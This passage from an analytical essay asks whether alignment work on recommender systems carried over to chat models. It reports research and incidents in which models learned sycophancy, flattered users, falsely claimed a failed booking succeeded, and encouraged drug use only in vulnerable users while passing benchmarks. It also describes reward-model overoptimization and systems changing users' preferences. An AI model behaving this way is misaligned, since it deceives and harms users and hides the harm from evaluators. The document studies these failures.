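None of these studies tests Russell's claim about predictability. To test it, researchers would have to check whether a recommender makes its users easier to predict, and whether training or selection favoured the recommender for that reason. The experiments measured opinions, feelings and time spent, but not how well a model could predict what people would click on next.

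zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum for such evidence. The post did not dispute that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described. Its author doubted that existing ones did, because changing people is hard. Any gain from making someone more predictable would probably be lost in the noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguished preferences from information. A recommender that introduces someone to a new channel may get many more clicks from them without changing what they want.

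Nobody who replied produced a direct test. One person pointed to Facebook's use of reinforcement learning for notifications, which at least gave a system a possible incentive to change people. Another thought that partisan news channels obviously change their viewers, so a recommender that leads people to those channels must change them too. That argument is plausible, but it supports only the claim about lasting change, and it would apply equally to a newsagent selling partisan newspapers.

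In the most useful reply, a commenter offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows them more of it. This may make them more extreme, and then they click on even more of it, as in the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues modelled. The commenter guessed that even if extreme posts made no one more predictable, training would still produce a recommender that showed so many of them, because they get clicks straight away.

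The evidence from Twitter fits the simpler explanation well, because Twitter's ranking predicted immediate reactions to each tweet, and angry tweets get reactions. The small effects in the field experiments also count against Russell's version, since only a recommender with a very long horizon gains by changing people slowly. But a few people could change quickly even if the average effect is small, and a system that could identify them would have more to gain.

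Which explanation is right may not matter to the user, but it matters to someone designing a remedy. If the simpler explanation is right, a better measure of what people value in the moment would remove much of the problem. If Russell is right, a recommender optimized for long-term results could still score higher on that measure by changing people.

The post's author proposed letting one group use a recommender while another group did not, then putting both in the same setting to see whether the first had become easier to predict. The commenter replied that this could show that people had changed but not why the system had changed them. A sharper test would offer the recommender a choice between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. A system that kept choosing the second would be giving up clicks now for more clicks later.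 The commenter did not know whether suitable items existed.

### What the 2022 simulation can show

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell wanted companies to be able to predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change its users.

Their model describes a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user, written xₜ · uₜ. The user picks one of the items the recommender offers, and their preferences then shift depending on what they saw.

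A company can observe its users' choices but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore assumed a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and trained a neural network on past choices to estimate what each user would want next. To predict the effect of a new recommender, they had it make recommendations, simulated the user's choice, added that choice to the user's history and repeated these steps. In their tests, this worked almost as well as knowing the true rule by which preferences changed. This would be harder on a real platform, because a new recommender could lead people into situations the old data does not cover.

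They also needed a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones, since people's tastes change anyway. Their solution was to compare users with how they would have turned out under some trusted alternative, such as a recommender that picks items at random. If sₜ stands for the preferences the user would have had in that case, the score against a recommender is the expected value of

D = Σ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ).

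Suppose a user's interest in extreme posts has risen to 0.9, but would have been 0.4 if they had been shown random posts. Each extreme post they choose adds the difference, 0.5, to the recommender's score. The score is low if the things people choose would also have appealed to them without the recommender's influence.

In the simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning made most users' preferences converge on the same point. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but it was weaker. When users were shown random items, their preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure, the reinforcement learning system did 35% worse than the myopic one, and the myopic one did 40% worse than a system that the researchers had penalised for shifting preferences. The penalised system still produced engagement.

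A random recommender is a debatable standard. Random items also change people, as Jiang and colleagues had found in their simulation, and few people would use a feed of random items. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes flag harmless changes, presumably including acquiring a taste for opera that the user is glad to have. They treat a high score as a reason to investigate further, which seems sensible.

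The simulation shows that if people's preferences respond to recommendations in a certain way, long-horizon training will exploit this, and that a company could detect the problem in advance. It cannot show that people do respond that way, because the researchers built in a rule for preference change from earlier theoretical work. They cited the emotional contagion experiment and others as evidence that content affects people, but wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". This was much more cautious than Russell's claims in *Human Compatible* three years earlier.

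A summary by CITRIS, a University of California research institute, was less careful. It reported that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". A reader would naturally take this to mean Facebook or YouTube, but the study had found shifts in preferences only among simulated users.

Google came close to testing whether recommenders change their users when it ran a three-week trial of SlateQ, its long-horizon ranking system for YouTube's homepage. Its engineers could have checked whether people who used SlateQ became easier to predict than those who used the myopic version, and whether SlateQ gave up early clicks to bring this about. Three weeks may have been too short for such a change to appear, though.

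## Whether work on recommenders would have carried over to general AI systems

Vendrov and Nixon's main reason for working on recommenders was that they expected it to help align general AI systems. That argument doesn't depend on how much feeds change people. Hardly anyone did the work before 2020, so nobody can measure what it would have produced. But chat models such as ChatGPT are much closer to the general agents that alignment researchers had in mind than anything available in 2019. If chat models developed the same problems as recommenders, or if researchers aligned them with methods borrowed from recommenders, the argument looks stronger.

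### Chat models that learned to please

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them, whether or not they are right, sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

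The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the ratings alone. OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, as it admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and YouTube had made the same mistake with clicks.

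Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had deliberately produced a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who rated its answers. After each round, they trained it to give more of the answers the users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then collected new conversations. The roughly 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of situation.

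| The user | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wants support for something harmful, such as drug use | Encouragement | Encourage it, and even advise on how to do it |
| Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | Leave out the risks |
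| Asks about a political issue | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for people who ask a chatbot about their drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the first experiment with only some users rewarding encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. The field experiments on feeds mostly measured averages, so they could have missed a similar pattern.

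The behaviour did not show up on standard tests either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to change the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began asking users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

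The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers considered their ratings realistic only for certain minorities of real people. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but not how common they are.

Williams and colleagues pointed out that companies train recommenders in the same way, by releasing a system, recording how people react and retraining it. They expected similar commercial incentives to shape language models. Meta was already training a chat model partly on the predicted probability that a user would react to an answer with a "Love" emoji, according to its researchers' paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). In live tests, users gave 28% more of these reactions, though the model also learned to earn them in ways the researchers had not wanted.

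Meta went further with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted what users would do, such as whether they would answer within ten minutes, and helped to select training examples. Meta then tested each new version in a week-long A/B test, measuring how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of eight versions did better than the one before, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much. Apart from the use of annotators, this process resembles the way YouTube developed its recommender in 2016.

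By 2026 some users were noticing that chatbots resembled social media. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, quotes one interviewee who thought chatbots that end every conversation with questions were "borrowing from social media". In March, ChatGPT users complained that it had begun ending answers with teasers, such as an offer to reveal the one thing doctors never think to check. elDiarioAR reported in *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* that one user resent the same message several times and got a different "one trick" each time. OpenAI did not answer the reporters' questions, so it is not publicly known whether the company had trained the model to prolong conversations.

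A system that did so might learn worse habits than teasers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. This is only a correlation, and people already attached to a chatbot probably talk to it for longer anyway. Engagement can also accompany real benefits. The developers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, train it partly on the predicted chance that a user will return. They argue in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) that people have to come back for the treatment to work, and that those who use Ash more improve more on a depression questionnaire.

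*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 were sycophantic on average across 30 tasks, but that newer models were not substantially worse than older ones. Vendrov and Nixon were right that recommenders and more general systems would share problems, but this does not establish that the same solutions would work for both.

### When the system can change its judge

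In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues developed a theory that covers both recommenders and chat models. Most alignment methods assume that people's preferences stay fixed. If a system can change them, its designers have to decide which version of a person's preferences to judge the result by.

The paper's main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first time at −100, but after he has changed, he rates each further time at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three. If the system stops, Bob returns to his original self, who would have wanted it never to start. No policy satisfies Bob both before and after he changes.

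Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might choose.

| Who judges each action | What the system does to the original Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | Converts him, if it looks at least three steps ahead |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if it looks only one step ahead |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
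| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at that moment, with the system forbidden to change him | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at that moment, with the system ignoring the future | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must prefer the result to no system at all | Leaves him alone |

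The first row describes long-horizon recommenders, because a click records what someone wants at the moment of clicking. The second is close to the usual way of training chat models, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. On this account, we should expect such training to produce flattery unless designers take special measures against it.

The objectives that protect Bob have other faults. A system that ignores the future will still serve clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of the user's trust comes later. One that needs the approval of every possible version of Bob will often do nothing at all, which would make it a poor tutor or therapist. The same figures could also describe someone who dislikes exercise until a coach persuades them otherwise, so the numbers can't settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues concluded that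 there may be no straightforward solution.

Carroll and colleagues' analysis is useful for judging OpenAI's plan, announced after the GPT-4o update, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people soon tire of. But they proved that, in a simple class of cases where the change in the user is permanent, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to change the user if the changed user is sufficiently easier to please. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes some bad incentives and adds others. YouTube saw the first effect when it tried longer horizons, partly to reduce clickbait.

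This is probably the best example of spillover so far. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan simulated preference shifts in recommenders in 2022, wrote the 2024 theory with Russell and two others, and then helped Williams run the experiments on chat models. The paper on those experiments also cites Krueger's work on hidden incentives, which used a toy news recommender. So the diagnosis carried over within a few years, through people who worked on both recommenders and chat models, but the fixes that Williams and colleagues tried came mostly from work on language models.

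### Where learning from comparisons came from

The main method for aligning chat models in the early 2020s was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) is a clear early example from an OpenAI team led by Paul Christiano. The team showed hired labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices, and a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

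The reward model gives each summary a score r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as likely as possible.

None of this was new in 2020. The formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their approach to reward modelling came from "learning to rank", a field that had used that approach to order search results, sometimes from people's ratings and sometimes from their clicks. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) traces many of its theoretical assumptions to work on "dueling bandits", algorithms that learn from which of two options wins. An early 2009 paper in that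 line, still cited in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), was about improving search engines.

RLHF therefore draws partly on work on search engines, which are closely related to recommender systems. A search engine also picks a few items from a huge number and learns from clicks, although it has a query to work from. But Stiennon and colleagues do not name recommenders as a source, and what RLHF took from search was ordinary engineering rather than any attempt to align a ranking system with its users' values. They could take the mathematics from published papers without having worked on a search engine. If anything, this suggests that alignment researchers would pick up useful methods whether or not they studied recommenders themselves.

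Christiano's career is harder to interpret. His 2016 proposal for Facebook's news feed looks more like an application of his alignment work than a source for it. The proposal included two of the three parts of RLHF, human judgements and a model that predicts them, and his best-known paper on the method came out the next year. But he had already co-written *Concrete Problems*, which contained the underlying idea.

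Language models also weakened the argument that recommenders were the best place to practise. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon could fairly say that researchers were testing scalable oversight on tiny mazes and simulated robots. A year later OpenAI had a system that wrote English, and anyone it hired could judge the results, so this research didn't require access to YouTube. With about 65,000 comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. They also learned about the difficulties of human feedback. Labelers in an earlier project had approved summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the team trained them closely and checked how often labelers and researchers agreed.

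Other lessons that recommenders could have taught were also available from games. The twelfth version of Meta's chat characters got a higher reward-model score than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but people who used it engaged 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized the model to a point where the reward model was unreliable, and decided to aim for a win rate of about 60% in future. Leike and colleagues had described the same failure in Atari games in 2018.

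Paid labelers could not show how a system affects the person using it over weeks or months. A labeler comparing two summaries has no stake in either and will never see the model again. Recommenders had been used for a decade by people who had a stake in the results and kept coming back, so earlier work on recommenders could have added most to the study of these longer-term effects.

### Whether it would have prevented the 2025 failure

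The GPT-4o update is a good test of this because OpenAI published an unusually full account of its decisions. The new model did well in offline tests, and then a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy, and it decided to release the model because of the signals from users. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

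More warnings would have added little to what OpenAI already knew. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged it. Alignment researchers had been measuring the problem in language models for years. The history in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) begins with tests published in 2022, in which larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and continues with a 2023 study of five assistants that gave way to users on matters of fact. Researchers could predict without studying recommenders that a chatbot trained on approval would flatter people, but the prediction was not enough to prevent it.

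Recommender research might have helped more with the decision to release. OpenAI trusted an A/B test over its testers, though the test measured roughly what the new reward had trained the model to produce. A team with experience of clickbait would have had reason to distrust that result. It might also have had a better measure ready, like YouTube's surveys asking viewers whether a video had been worth their time. A chatbot company could ask people a week later whether they were glad of the advice they had received, though flattered users might well say yes. Experience with recommenders also didn't reliably change what companies did. Facebook knew the limits of engagement when it weakened its "bad for the world" model.

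I think some work on recommenders could have carried over, and the most promising area is harm that builds up slowly. In 2022 a British coroner ruled that posts about self-harm had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, and found that platforms' algorithms had shown her material she never asked for. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* (2026) describes research that puts such cases in the same class as chatbots that reinforce delusions. In both, each post or answer may look harmless, so checks on single outputs can miss the harm done by the whole sequence. RLHF has the same problem because raters score one response at a time. If alignment researchers had spent the late 2010s working out how to evaluate months of exposure to a feed, chatbot companies could have used the results in 2025. But the work would have needed the platforms'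 data, which few outsiders could get.

### What alignment research offered recommenders

Researchers also applied ideas from general AI alignment to recommenders. *What are you optimizing for* first appeared in 2020 with Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell as its named authors. A 2021 version added Vendrov and Nixon, whose employer had not allowed earlier versions to name them. Both had argued that work on recommenders would carry over to general AI, and by then they were also working in the other direction.

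Stray and colleagues thought that companies could not keep up with the interests of billions of users by training a classifier for each problem. Each round could take months or years, and designers mostly noticed problems that affected people like themselves. Alignment research offered alternatives, such as using Hadfield-Menell's inverse reward design to work out what a company's mixture of metrics is meant to achieve, or showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matched their goals.

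The paper proposed these methods but did not test them on a recommender. Its best working example came from outside alignment research. A food donation service had asked drivers, donors, recipients and staff to help build models of their preferences, and then used the models' votes to decide where each delivery should go. The participants considered the new system fairer than the old one, and it also distributed the food better.

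The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues involved many more people, including employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They merged four existing lists of values and asked about 40 members of Partnership on AI to rate how much each value mattered for a particular kind of recommender. They also showed how a news service might make its recommendations more politically diverse. They drew on fairness, well-being and human rights as well as alignment, and did not try to offer a general theory. The problems they left open included how to design controls that people would use and how to optimise for long-term outcomes, both of which Vendrov and Nixon had hoped to solve in 2019.

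Hoang's non-profit project, Tournesol, collects volunteers' judgements about which YouTube videos should be recommended more often, and bases its own public recommendations on them. This is close to what Christiano had wanted from Facebook, except that contributors judge what should be promoted in general instead of what they would like to see themselves. Tournesol also doesn't need YouTube's permission. However, its volunteers are few and unusual, and anyone with enough fake accounts could try to distort the results. Hoang and his collaborators regard such problems as central to any alignment method that relies on many people's judgements, which is another argument that work on recommenders would carry over to general AI systems.

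Progress in general AI, rather than alignment theory, may have contributed the most to aligning recommenders. Language models can read the typed requests that Vendrov and Nixon imagined in 2019, and *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) argues that they could also learn from comments and reviews, in which people explain why they liked something. Engineers have begun to apply direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF, to recommendation, and *RGAlign-Rec* (2026) cites examples. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a method for aligning language-model recommenders with human values.

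These systems raise questions of their own, such as why a language model follows one cue about a user over another. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports tests in which a language model reordered items when a user's interests and politics suggested different rankings. The researchers could identify which cue the model followed, and three different models behaved alike, but they could not explain why the models weighed the cues that way.

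### Who has taken up the subject since 2020

Much of the work on recommenders by alignment researchers has come from people connected with Russell's centre at Berkeley. Stray had moved there from Partnership on AI by 2022, and later led the test of alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Carroll and Dragan were also at Berkeley. Efforts elsewhere were smaller. For *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Francisco Carvalho simulated people who either cooperated with their contacts or cheated them, and a recommender that suggested new contacts to anyone dissatisfied. People with honest contacts didn't need the recommender, so it could get more use by introducing them to cheats. Recommenders trained for engagement usually, though not always, left the simulated society worse off than those trained to encourage cooperation.

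Some effective altruists still considered the subject neglected in the mid-2020s. One, who had discussed it with Hoang, knew of no non-profit except Tournesol working on YouTube's algorithm. He worried that bad recommenders would leave voters and politicians misinformed about AI and make a race between countries more likely. His reasons had little to do with Vendrov and Nixon's, and he did not expect recommenders to teach researchers how to align a general agent. He recommended the work mainly to people who thought superintelligence was more than ten years away.
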